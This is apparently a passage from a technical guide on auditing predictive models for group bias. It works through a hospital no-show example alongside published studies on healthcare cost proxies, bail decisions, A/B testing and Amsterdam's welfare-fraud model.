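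At the cut-off score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. To estimate how this affected enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised Black patients' share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

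The model did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the next year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The score predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an audit that used cost as the outcome would have found almost nothing wrong.

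Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the score repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting an outcome that combined health with cost cut the difference to 7,758, a fall of 84%.

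The count of conditions is also imperfect, because a condition appears in the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients with less access to care are probably sicker than their files show. If so, the true gap was larger than the measured one. The hospital can similarly check whether "did not attend" captures the outcome it cares about. If many B patients ring to cancel on the morning of the appointment and the system records them as cancelled, their slots are just as empty, but the model doesn't learn to predict those empty slots.

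### Changing the training

When the outcome the model predicts is sound, developers can change the training data, the training process or the model's scores. Jesus and colleagues include 15 methods of these three kinds in Aequitas Flow.

*Reweighting* makes some records count more than others during training. Amsterdam did this with its welfare-fraud model. The best-known formula weights records so that group and outcome look unrelated, but it would do harm at the hospital. No-shows are 12% of all patients and group B is 20%, so if the two were unrelated, 2.4% of the records would be B no-shows. The true figure is 4%, so the formula gives each B no-show a weight of 0.6 and each A no-show a weight of 1.2. The model would then underestimate how often B patients miss appointments, and the clerk would phone fewer of them. The formula suits a fraud model trained on records in which officials over-reported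 one group. The hospital should do the opposite and count each B no-show, say, twice. The scores would then overstate B's risk, so the hospital could use them to rank patients but not as probabilities.

*Constraints* require the training program to minimise errors while keeping a chosen gap below a limit, but the gap can exceed that limit on new records. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that large networks satisfied such constraints on the training data but broke them on the test data, and were sometimes less fair than networks trained in the ordinary way. Even when a constraint worked, it could make the model less fair on another characteristic. A hospital that narrows the gap between A and B therefore has to recheck the results for men and women too. Lenders have the same problem with more groups, and one engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues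 described working through a grid of two by seven.

*Separate thresholds* keep the same model but give each group its own cut-off. Suppose the hospital raises A's threshold and lowers B's, so that 150 calls move from A to B. The 150 A patients who lose a call include 42 no-shows, and the 150 B patients who gain one include 36. The share of no-shows caught falls to 438 of 800 (54.75%) in group A and rises to 216 of 400 (54%) in group B. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 0.75, and the clerk finds 654 no-shows instead of 660.

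Little accuracy is lost because the hospital swaps only patients near the threshold, whose risks are similar. This helps to explain a result that Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They adjusted thresholds by group in programmes with limited places in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and disparities shrank substantially with negligible loss of accuracy. In a second 2021 study, they compared methods on four policy problems. Separate thresholds removed disparities consistently, while many other methods worked on only some of the problems.

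Later results limit how far that finding extends. In Hays and colleagues' tests, picking the least unequal model usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but for one type of model on mortgage data it reduced accuracy by about 5%. In Laakom and colleagues' 2025 experiments, fairness techniques sometimes widened the gap on new records, but the experiments concerned changes to training, not to thresholds. The 2021 result is strongest for programmes like the one studied, which offer help, have a fixed number of places and judge the model on the people at the top of its list. That description fits the hospital but not a lender, which loses money on each bad loan and has no fixed number to approve.

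### The legal risk of separate thresholds

With separate thresholds, two patients with the same score can get different treatment because of their group. Under American law that may be disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so a vendor of hiring software cannot use this remedy for those groups, even if it works well.

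Lenders do much more than avoid separate thresholds. Many of Black and colleagues' participants said their firms keep group data away from model developers, and some developers may not even see the test results. One engineer described developers who were told only that they had to change a model, not what was wrong with it. Black and colleagues think firms read the law too strictly, though they don't argue the point in that paper. Several lenders were comfortable with developers training many models without group data and using the data only to choose among them. The hospital does this when it picks candidate 2.

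In the lawsuit described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), the lenders' trade group argues that the rule pushes its members towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits. If the association is right, a lender that finds a disparity has very few lawful ways to act on it.

If the hospital's groups are ethnic groups, it should get legal advice before using a separate threshold for each, especially if it receives federal money. It can avoid the legal question by lowering the threshold for everyone and paying for more calls. This reaches the group B no-shows just below the current threshold without taking calls away from anyone, but some of the extra calls will go to group A, so the gap will close more slowly. Sending a text message to every patient below the threshold would cost less than the extra calls.

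### Auditing again on the same records

The hospital could rerun the audit on the same 10,000 appointments each time the vendor revises the model, but the results would gradually make the model look better than it is. Suppose the vendor tries 20 revisions and none of them helps, so the true gap is still 15 points, and the standard error is 3 points. If each audit's error were independent of the others, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps would average about 9.4 points. There would be a 62% chance that at least one revision measured 10 points or less, and the vendor would submit that revision and pass.

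The revisions' errors are not independent, because all the revisions are tested on the same patients and flag mostly the same people. If half the error variance is common to all 20, the best revision shows about 11 points instead of 9.4, which is still four points better than the true value, even without any cheating.

Gillis and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They split each data set into 60% for the lender's model, 20% for the search and 20% that neither used. The table gives the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused, in percentage points.

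| Data set and groups | On the records used for the search | On untouched records |
|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans, short and long credit histories | 13.9 to 3.3 | 10.2 to 2.3 |
| German credit, men and women | 12.3 to 0 | 6.9 to 4.7 |

The home-loan result mostly held up, but the German one mostly didn't because the search had only 200 records for 56 characteristics. It found a model that refused no good borrowers in those records, but the same model refused 21% of good borrowers in records the search hadn't used.

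Gillis and colleagues report that the gap still narrowed on held-out records in 15 of 18 tests, which they take as evidence that their results generalise. But an alternative model also has to meet the lender's needs, and by the paper's figures it rarely did. The new model was no worse than the old one on both overall error rates in only 2 of the 18 tests, or 3 with the half-point of slack that the method allows in some of them. In the German test in the table, it approved 62% of defaulters, compared with 34% under the old model. A lender would see that as a change in lending policy rather than an equally good model. An audit rerun on fresh records should therefore recheck the model's performance as well as the gap.

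Holding back a second set of records does not help if developers keep consulting it. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* found that fairness gains from tuning on a held-out set did not carry over to the test data. One lender in Black and colleagues' study limits how many times its developers can run a bias estimator. The limit is meant to stop developers from working out people's race from the results, but it also keeps the estimates reliable.

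The hospital should therefore give its records separate jobs:

- *Training:* the vendor's records, which end on 31 March.
- *Comparison:* the 10,000 appointments from May to August. The vendor can see these results in detail, because it needs them to find the cause of a gap. The hospital logs every run.
- *Final check:* new appointments from 1 September onwards, which someone outside the project holds. The hospital runs one chosen model on them, once.

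If the model fails the final check and the vendor revises it in response, the appointments used in that check become comparison data, and the hospital has to collect a new final set, which takes some months. For a model that predicts reoffending within six months, collecting a new set can take most of a year, so it is worth reserving a large final set at the start.

The comparison set should also be large enough to tell the candidates apart, and the final set large enough to support the verdict. Using the 10,000 appointments for both purposes would give each more records, but it would bias the verdict as described above.

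### The decision and the record

After the final check, the hospital has four possible decisions.

| Decision | When it fits | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The whole interval for the gap is within the tolerance, and the model beats present practice for both groups | Launch for reminder calls only, with a date for the next audit |
| Go with limits | The evidence is inconclusive, and mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse | Use the model at one site for three months, with a rule for stopping |
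| Revise | The model fails, and the developers have found a cause they can fix | Delay the launch and reserve new records for the next check |
| Abandon | No candidate beats present practice for the worst-served group, or nobody can record the right outcome | Phone patients at random, or text them all |

Suppose candidate 2 gets the same results on 10,000 new appointments. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 15 points, so the audit is inconclusive. Going ahead with limits is defensible here because a wasted call does no harm and the hospital makes no calls today. The same result for a model that cut off people's benefits would be a reason to wait.

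In lending, someone other than the developers or the people who ran the audit often makes the decision. Participants told Black and colleagues that an executive can reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Lenders write a memo to justify the choice to regulators. One participant said the memo describes the model, its variables, its performance, the test results, and any viable alternatives with the reasons for taking or rejecting them. Others said that such memos often defend a decision already made, and that some firms care more about showing regulators that they searched for a better model than about finding one.

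The hospital's record should include those items and a few that make it harder to write the memo backwards:

- every candidate it compared, including the ones it dropped, with results for each group
- the number of audits it ran on the comparison records, and the date of the single run on the final set
- the suspected cause of the gap, the check that supports it, and any checks that pointed elsewhere
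- the cost of the chosen model in no-shows found, for each group separately
- the name of the person who decided, and the least unequal candidate that person turned down, with the reason

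## Auditing during a shadow run or an A/B test

Suppose the hospital goes ahead with candidate 2 within limits. Every rate it has measured so far comes from appointments that were over before anyone ran the model. Those records can't show whether next winter's patients will resemble last summer's, whether the clerk will phone the people on the list, or whether the calls will get them to come. Even if the model identified every no-show in group B, it wouldn't help them if the clerk's calls were in a language they don't speak.

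A cautious organisation answers these questions in stages, each of which affects more people. In a shadow run, the model scores real bookings but nobody acts on the scores. A small randomised trial then lets the scores affect some patients, followed by a wider release if the results are good. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends this order for medical models, with an early study of how clinicians use the model before the randomised trial. Amsterdam also tested its welfare-fraud model in a shadow run and then a pilot. An organisation that skips the shadow run may discover faults in its data feed only after they cause mistakes about real people.

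### The shadow run

The hospital first freezes the model, so that the vendor can't change it midway. The model scores each booking two days ahead, as it would in use, and the system stores the score where the clerk can't see it. After the appointment, the auditor adds the outcome and calculates the same rates as before for the same groups.

According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, a silent run tests whether a model's inputs arrive reliably and whether the amount of missing data changes in real time. For example, one clinic's bookings might reach the hospital's main system a day late, so its short-notice appointments never get a score. Suppose these appointments account for 60 of group B's 400 no-shows and 16 of group A's 800. If the model had scored them, it would have caught about 29 of the 60 and 9 of the 16. Without those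 scores, the share of no-shows it catches falls from 48% to 41% in group B and from 58% to 57% in group A, and the gap grows from 10 points to 16. An audit of past records would miss this, because the archive includes the late bookings without showing that they arrived late.

A shadow run doesn't supply missing outcomes, so a bank that runs a model silently still never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Recorded outcomes can also mislead. In *The silent trial*, a model reads kidney ultrasound scans to find obstructions, and a kidney counts as obstructed if the patient had surgery. The paper acknowledges that surgery also depends on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgement. If surgeons operated less readily on one group, the shadow run would count some correct flags in that group as mistakes.

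*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes bias checks across subgroups as a core requirement of ethics boards at this stage, but a check can be too small to support its conclusion. *P-WIN deployment* concludes that a model predicting critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit was fair because no difference between groups was statistically significant. The model caught 83% of deterioration events among white patients and 57% among Black patients (P = 0.07). The published intervals imply that the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 50 points, so the verdict under the three-way rule described earlier would be "insufficient information". The paper also left out subgroups with fewer than 10 events.

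Many medical models never get a prospective test. Researchers could link only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025 to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). An earlier review, *Transforming sepsis management*, says that transparent reporting of results by subgroup is even rarer than prospective trials. A buyer will therefore seldom find a published bias check from live use, and would have to run its own. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

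### A judge with and without the scores

A shadow run can't show what staff will do with a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial that tested this in the bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin, and describes it as the first of its kind in criminal justice. The tool in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

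A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the number was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation. Prosecutors couldn't see the pending numbers, so they couldn't steer a case towards either arm. The first year's data cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first hearing. The table shows how many the judge released on a signature, calculated from the published counts.

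| Group | Hearings | Released without printout | Released with printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,891 | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Women | 400 | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 1,491 | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| White men | 757 | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 71.3% | 70.1% |

The printout hardly changed the overall figure, but the gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12.0 points. The 95% interval for that growth runs from −2 to 15 points, so the raw counts alone aren't enough to establish a real increase.

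Imai and colleagues went further and compared people who would behave alike, an approach they call principal fairness. A "safe" person would cause no trouble whatever the judge decided, a "preventable" one would cause trouble only if released, and a "risky" one would cause trouble either way. Among people who were not "safe" with respect to violent crime, the printout significantly widened the gap between the judge's decisions for men and women. It had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men, and the trial included too few women to compare them by race. The printout also seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk, which suggests that it didn't help the judge distinguish higher-risk women from lower-risk ones.

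Nobody can observe which type a person is, so the analysis assumes that the records include everything the judge relied on. But the judge also read a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Relaxing the assumption left the results much the same, though the estimates for women became less certain.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same hearings to test whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the printout. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the printout and 24% with it. The recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in about 70% of the disagreements. An audit of the recommendations alone would therefore have misdescribed about a quarter of the actual decisions.

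The randomisation makes it possible to count mistakes even though nobody knows whether a person on cash bail would have come back to court without it. The table shows the people the judge released on a signature, as a share of everyone in each arm.

| Released on a signature | Without printout (943 people) | With printout (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court, so the release was a mistake | 218 (23.12%) | 221 (23.31%) |
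| Came to court, so the release was right | 487 (51.64%) | 484 (51.05%) |

Because printouts were assigned at random, the share of people who would come to court if released should be about the same in both arms, even though nobody knows that share. With the printout, the judge correctly released 0.59 percentage points fewer of them, and so must have wrongly demanded bail from 0.59 points more. Adding the 0.19 points of extra wrong releases gives 0.78 points more mistakes, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore found no improvement. They also found that automatically following the recommendations would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by demanding bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

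The same subtraction works within each group. The bank in the earlier example could show loan officers the model's scores for a random half of applications. It could then measure how showing the scores changes wrongful refusals among city applicants and among rural applicants, without lending to anyone its officers would refuse.

All these results come from the trial's first year. Randomisation ended in 2019, and *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarised the final report for the county in January 2024, about six and a half years after the trial began.

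### What to randomise

A trial gives misleading results if the treatment in one arm affects people in the other, which statisticians call spillover or interference. Suppose the hospital's clerk notices that the model often flags recently registered patients and starts phoning such patients in the other arm too. The two arms become more alike, and the trial understates the model's effect. In Dane County, the same judge heard cases with and without the printout, so what the judge learned from the printouts could have affected decisions in the other cases. Imai and colleagues assumed that this didn't happen and reported supporting evidence from their data.

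| Chance assigns | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each appointment | Simple, and gives the most separate cases | One patient can be in both arms |
| Each patient | Each patient gets the same treatment every time | The clerk can carry habits from one arm to the other |
| Each clerk | No clerk uses both systems | Clerks differ, and there are few of them |
| Each ward or site | Little can leak between arms | Sites differ in their mix of groups |

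*Progress in sepsis prediction models* calls randomising whole wards or hospitals the gold standard for decision-support systems, but notes that such evidence is still scarce. One reason is that these trials need larger samples. Patients of the same clerk have more similar results than patients picked at random, so each extra one adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of appointments per clerk and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 500 appointments per clerk and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs about six times as many appointments.

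The hospital's best choice is probably to randomise patients within group A and group B separately, so that each group splits evenly between the arms. It can limit spillover by having one clerk work from the model's list and another handle the old reminders.

### The hospital's numbers

Half the patients get reminders under the old rule, a text message to anyone who missed their last appointment. For the other half, the model decides whom a clerk phones. Suppose missed appointments fall from 10% to 9% in group A and stay at 20% in group B. The calculation uses the same variance formula as before. For group A:

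> variance = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.1719
>
> group A appointments per arm = 0.1719 × (2.80 ÷ 0.01)² = about 13,500

The 2.80 is the sum of the two z values used earlier (1.96 and 0.84), and 0.01 is the one-point fall. Group A makes up 80% of appointments, so each arm needs about 16,900 appointments in total, and the trial needs about 34,000.

Showing that the calls help group A more than group B is much harder. If the trial has N appointments, each arm has 0.4N from group A and 0.1N from group B. The variances of the two groups' effects add up:

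> 0.1719 ÷ 0.4N + (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.1N = 3.63 ÷ N
>
> N = 3.63 × (2.80 ÷ 0.01)² = about 285,000

Group B accounts for 3.2 of the 3.63 because it is small and its rate is closer to 50%. If the hospital handles 10,000 suitable appointments every four months, it will take about 14 months to reach 34,000 and nine and a half years to reach 285,000.

After 34,000 appointments, group A's fall would probably be statistically significant, and group B's result would be zero, give or take 1.9 points. These results wouldn't justify reporting that the calls work for A and not for B. The two effects differ by one point, with a standard error of about one point, and the trial had only a 16% chance of detecting that difference. Recruiting 58% of the patients from group B would reduce the 285,000 appointments needed to about 151,000, which is still too many.

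The hospital can instead test whether the model makes things worse for group B. If the calls make no difference to B, the trial needs about 49,000 appointments to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of two percentage points or more in B's no-show rate, with a 5% risk of wrongly ruling it out. This takes under two years, and the hospital could shorten it by recruiting more patients from group B.

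*Towards Inclusive Software Engineering Through A/B Testing* (Niculescu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes how Microsoft's engineers make a test large enough to detect effects in smaller groups. They calculate the sample each group needs, divide it by the group's share of users, and use the largest result as the total sample. Under this rule, the hospital would need about 246,000 appointments to detect a one-point fall in group B as well. It would need about 60,000 to detect a fall from 20% to 18%, which is proportionally the same as group A's.

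Their advice came from a test of two designs for the setup screens on a new Windows computer. About 150 paid participants tried each design, and overall there was no significant difference in how many signed up for Microsoft's services. But with the lighter design, women signed up for Office 365 39% more often and men 39% less often. These differences were only borderline significant because the team had not recruited enough people to test for them. The team could see them only because half the recruits happened to be women. With the usual, mostly male sample, the older design would probably have won.

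Niculescu and colleagues found it impractical to recruit extra people from particular groups, because characteristics overlap and some are unknown when a test begins. The hospital doesn't have the second problem, because it knows each patient's group at booking.

### What to track and when to stop

The main outcome should be no-shows among everyone assigned to each arm, including flagged patients whom the clerk never reached. Leaving them out would make the model look better and remove more people from whichever group is harder to reach. The hospital should also count, for each group, how many flagged patients the clerk phoned, how many answered and how many complained. If no-shows in group B don't fall, these counts can show whether the clerk skipped these patients, couldn't reach them, or reached them to no effect.

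The model's arm gets phone calls and the other arm gets texts, so the trial can't separate the effect of the model's choices from the effect of the calls. To separate them, the hospital needs a third arm in which the clerk makes the same number of calls to patients picked at random.

Calls can distort the measured error rates because they change the outcomes. Candidate 2 flags 464 of every 800 group A patients who would miss their appointments. If calls persuade 80 of them to come, the model's arm will have 384 flagged no-shows out of 720, or 53%. Group B's share caught stays at 48%, so the measured gap shrinks to 5 points, although the model's actual gap is still 10. Silently scoring patients in the old-reminder arm and calculating the error rates there avoids this problem.

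The hospital should write its stopping rules before the trial. It might stop at once if the model leaves more than 5% of either group's bookings unscored, and call a meeting if group B's no-show rate rises by two percentage points. It should not stop early just because group A's benefit is clear, because the result for group B will still be very uncertain. Someone also has to be able to switch the model off. Microsoft, for example, sends both versions of a feature to each computer in advance, so that a central service can quickly return everyone to the old one.

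Microsoft also requires teams to test on employees or volunteers before ordinary users. This protects most people, but the share of women among the volunteers differs greatly from that in the population. A fault that affects a group with few volunteers may go unnoticed until the general release.

### Checking results as they arrive

Stopping rules require repeated looks at the data, which ordinary tests don't allow for. An auditor who tests at the 5% level ten times as the data build up has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg et al., 2023) offers a solution in which the auditor bets pretend money against the claim that the model treats two groups equally.

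In the hospital's shadow run, the auditor could start with a stake of 1 and pair each group B no-show with one from group A. For each pair, the auditor bets a fraction of the stake that the model caught the A patient and missed the B patient:

> new stake = old stake × (1 + bet × (A caught − B caught))

"A caught" is 1 if the model flagged the A patient and 0 if it didn't, and likewise for B. With a bet of 0.2, the stake grows by 20% if the model caught only the A patient, shrinks by 20% if it caught only the B patient, and otherwise stays the same. If the model catches both groups equally often, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore declare a gap as soon as the stake reaches 20. The auditor can also change the bet from pair to pair, as long as they set it before seeing that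 pair's result.

Candidate 2 catches 58% of A's no-shows and 48% of B's. It will catch only the A patient in about 30% of pairs and only the B patient in about 20%, so the stake will reach 20 after about 300 pairs on average. An ordinary test with the same 5% risk needs about 305 pairs for an 80% chance of finding the gap, and the auditor can check its result only once. Group B has about 100 no-shows a month, so collecting 300 pairs would take about three months. If the gap suddenly became much larger, the stake would grow faster and the auditor would know sooner.

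This version tests for any gap, but the hospital has already accepted a gap of up to 10 percentage points. To test against that tolerance, the auditor subtracts 0.10 from each pair's result before multiplying by the bet. As with an ordinary test, a stake that stays low doesn't prove that the model is fair.

### Tests without group data

LinkedIn runs hundreds of A/B tests a day and can't write a bias plan for each one. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, look for growing inequality between individual users, whatever group they belong to. They use the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare incomes. For a measure x, such as each person's number of visits:

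> A = 1 − [average of x^(1 − ε)]^(1 ÷ (1 − ε)) ÷ [average of x]

Here ε measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality and is unrelated to the privacy budget ε. The index is 0 when everyone has the same x and rises as x becomes more unequal.

Suppose a website has ten users who each visit once a day, and a new feature doubles the total to 20 visits. If everyone now visits twice, the Atkinson index of inequality stays at 0. If four users average 4.25 visits and the other six average 0.5, the total is still 20, but the index rises to 0.22 when its inequality-aversion parameter, ε, is 0.5. This means that a person whose aversion to inequality matches that ε would give up to 22% of the visits to have the rest spread equally.

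To choose ε, LinkedIn asks managers to imagine a site with a million weekly sessions, 95% of them from the more active half of users, and to say how many sessions they would give up to make the split 70 to 30. By the formula, a manager who would accept a total as low as 750,000 has an ε of about 0.5.

For each test, LinkedIn subtracts the old version's index from the new version's index, divides the difference by its standard error, and compares the result with the normal distribution. The standard error is the square root of the sum of σ² ÷ n for the two arms. (The paper's printed formula leaves out the square root.) LinkedIn also extrapolates to all its members, because a feature tested only on active users can narrow the differences among them while leaving everyone else further behind.

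After a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that changes with no average effect often affected some users. One promotion did no harm on average but increased inequality, and LinkedIn cancelled it. Faster pages, a version of the app for slow connections, and notifications for new members helped the least active members most. Bundling notifications for the busiest members also reduced inequality. The teams that made the changes often had not intended these effects.

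The index uses only each person's x, so it needs no group data, but ignoring groups is also its main weakness as a bias test. If a feature took visits from women and gave the same number to equally active men, the index wouldn't change. For yes-or-no outcomes, it gives no information beyond the average. With an ε of 0.5, the index of a group with attendance rate p is 1 − p. In the hospital's trial, overall attendance rises from 88% to 88.8%, so the index improves from 0.12 to 0.112, even though the gap between the groups has widened.

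An organisation that does have group data can use a method from Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*. Their statistic measures how far k groups are from having equal averages:

> D = k ÷ (k − 1) × sum over groups of (group's average ÷ sum of all the averages − 1 ÷ k)²

D is 0 if all the averages are equal and 1 if only one group has an average above zero. With two groups, D is the difference between the averages divided by their sum, then squared. The hospital's no-show rates of 10% and 20% give (10 ÷ 30)² = 0.111, and the rates of 9% and 20% in the model's arm give (11 ÷ 29)² = 0.144, so the model's arm is further from parity. If the hospital counted attendance instead, D would rise only from 0.0035 to 0.0041, and an automatic alert could easily miss the change.

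Friedberg and colleagues simulated 1,000 A/B tests at a time, of which 5% affected two groups differently. Their method raised no false alarms and found 74% of the real differences. Directly comparing the groups' gains found 78%, but with a false-discovery figure of 81%. The simulation may favor their method, because the simulated changes multiply people's activity. A change that raises everyone's visits by 5% adds more visits in the busier group, and a test that compares added visits would count that as a difference.

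LinkedIn applied the alert to a real programme from 2021, which ran over 100 experiments to increase visits. The company kept 2% of members out of all the experiments for comparison. The alert showed that the programme had moved men and women further from parity. A search across 15 characteristics traced the difference to inactive members, among whom men responded more while women visited less. By January 2022 the pattern had faded, and the intervals for inactive men and women overlapped.

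### Consent, and testing a model under suspicion

A shadow run can leave a patient worse off, because staff don't see the model's warnings even when they are correct. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem for models that detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Withholding useful information complicates informed consent and equipoise, the principle that a trial is ethical only while doctors are unsure which arm is better. Withholding the warnings is defensible at the start of a shadow run, when nobody knows whether they are right. It becomes harder to justify as evidence builds up, so the hospital should set an end date.

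Asking for consent in a randomised trial can distort the results, as using a volunteer panel can, particularly if group B refuses more often. Telling people which arm they are in can also change their behaviour. The Dane County analysis assumes that arrested people did not react to the printout, and Imai and colleagues thought those people might not know whether the judge had one. Harvard's review board approved that trial.

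The harder objection to a trial is that the model may treat some of the people in it unfairly. The hospital knows that Candidate 2 catches a smaller share of group B's no-shows. The argument for a trial is that present practice may serve group B worse, and that launching without a trial would expose everyone. The strength of that argument depends on what happens to the people the model flags. The hospital can keep sending the old texts in both arms and add phone calls in one, so that nobody gets less than today. A welfare office can't do the equivalent with a model that picks people for investigation, because a wrong flag harms someone during the trial as much as afterwards. It could first use the model only to remove people from the list its present method produces, with inspectors checking a random sample of those removed.

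Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for testing the high-risk systems on the Act's list in real-world conditions, outside the supervised "sandboxes" that national authorities run. The list includes hiring and decisions on public benefits, but probably not reminder calls. The provider must register the test and get the national authority to approve its plan. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions. For law enforcement, the Act waives consent where asking for it would prevent the test, but then the test must not harm the participants.

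Article 60 also limits a test to six months, with one possible six-month extension. At 10,000 appointments every four months, the hospital would have 30,000 after a full year, fewer than the 34,000 it needs just to show the benefit to group A. A provider bound by the limit would have to recruit at several sites at once or settle for ruling out only large harms.

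## How audits fared in Amsterdam and New York

Amsterdam put a welfare model through most of the steps described above, including a comparison with current practice, a shadow run, a correction and a live pilot. The model looked fair on stored records but unfair in the pilot, and the city dropped it. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software since July 2023. Few have done so, and the published audits leave out a lot.

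### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article produced with MIT Technology Review. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to do the first check in place of the caseworker. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

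The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file, and flagged those above 0.56. It did not use nationality or gender, and the city dropped age after hearing from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the experiment, which it thought disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

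Past investigations are a poor sample of applicants. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a group of investigative journalists reports that more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real ones. This changes what a score means. If half the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserve investigation, Bayes' rule converts a score of 0.56 as follows:

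> real odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%

A threshold that seems to mean "more likely than not" would therefore flag people with a one in eleven chance of a real problem. To flag only people with at least an even chance, the city would have needed a threshold of 0.93. The calculation assumes that the 7% figure is about right, that good applications look the same in both sets of records, and that bad ones do too.

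Past investigations also reflect the choices of whoever opened them. Weerts (2026) points out in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report commissioned by the Dutch human rights institute, that checking one group more often uncovers more offences in that group and so distorts the picture of it.

### The city's measure and the first results

Amsterdam judged fairness by the "false positive share", the proportion of each group that was wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should face them at the same rate. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to measure because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flagged, while the false positive rate and the miss rate require them for everybody.

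The city then ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the first model's results by citizenship. The miss rates are calculated from the other published figures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
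| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| Miss rate | 56% | 41% | 0.73 |

Being flagged harms people here, so the first three rows show non-Dutch applicants worse off. The model also missed more of the Dutch applicants who deserved investigation. Only the false discovery rate shows Dutch applicants worse off, and it is the only one of the five measures within the 80% rule's band. By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

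The city's measure makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does. In these figures, 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. A corrected model could have met the city's target exactly by cutting the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch 13.70%. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

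The 47% and 60% figures are also far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged. Either the figures cover people already under suspicion, or the experts called applications "investigation worthy" much more readily than caseworkers did. In both cases, the figures are a weak guide to what would happen to ordinary applicants.

The city also audited its caseworkers, which few organisations do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

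### Reweighting, and a pilot that reversed the bias

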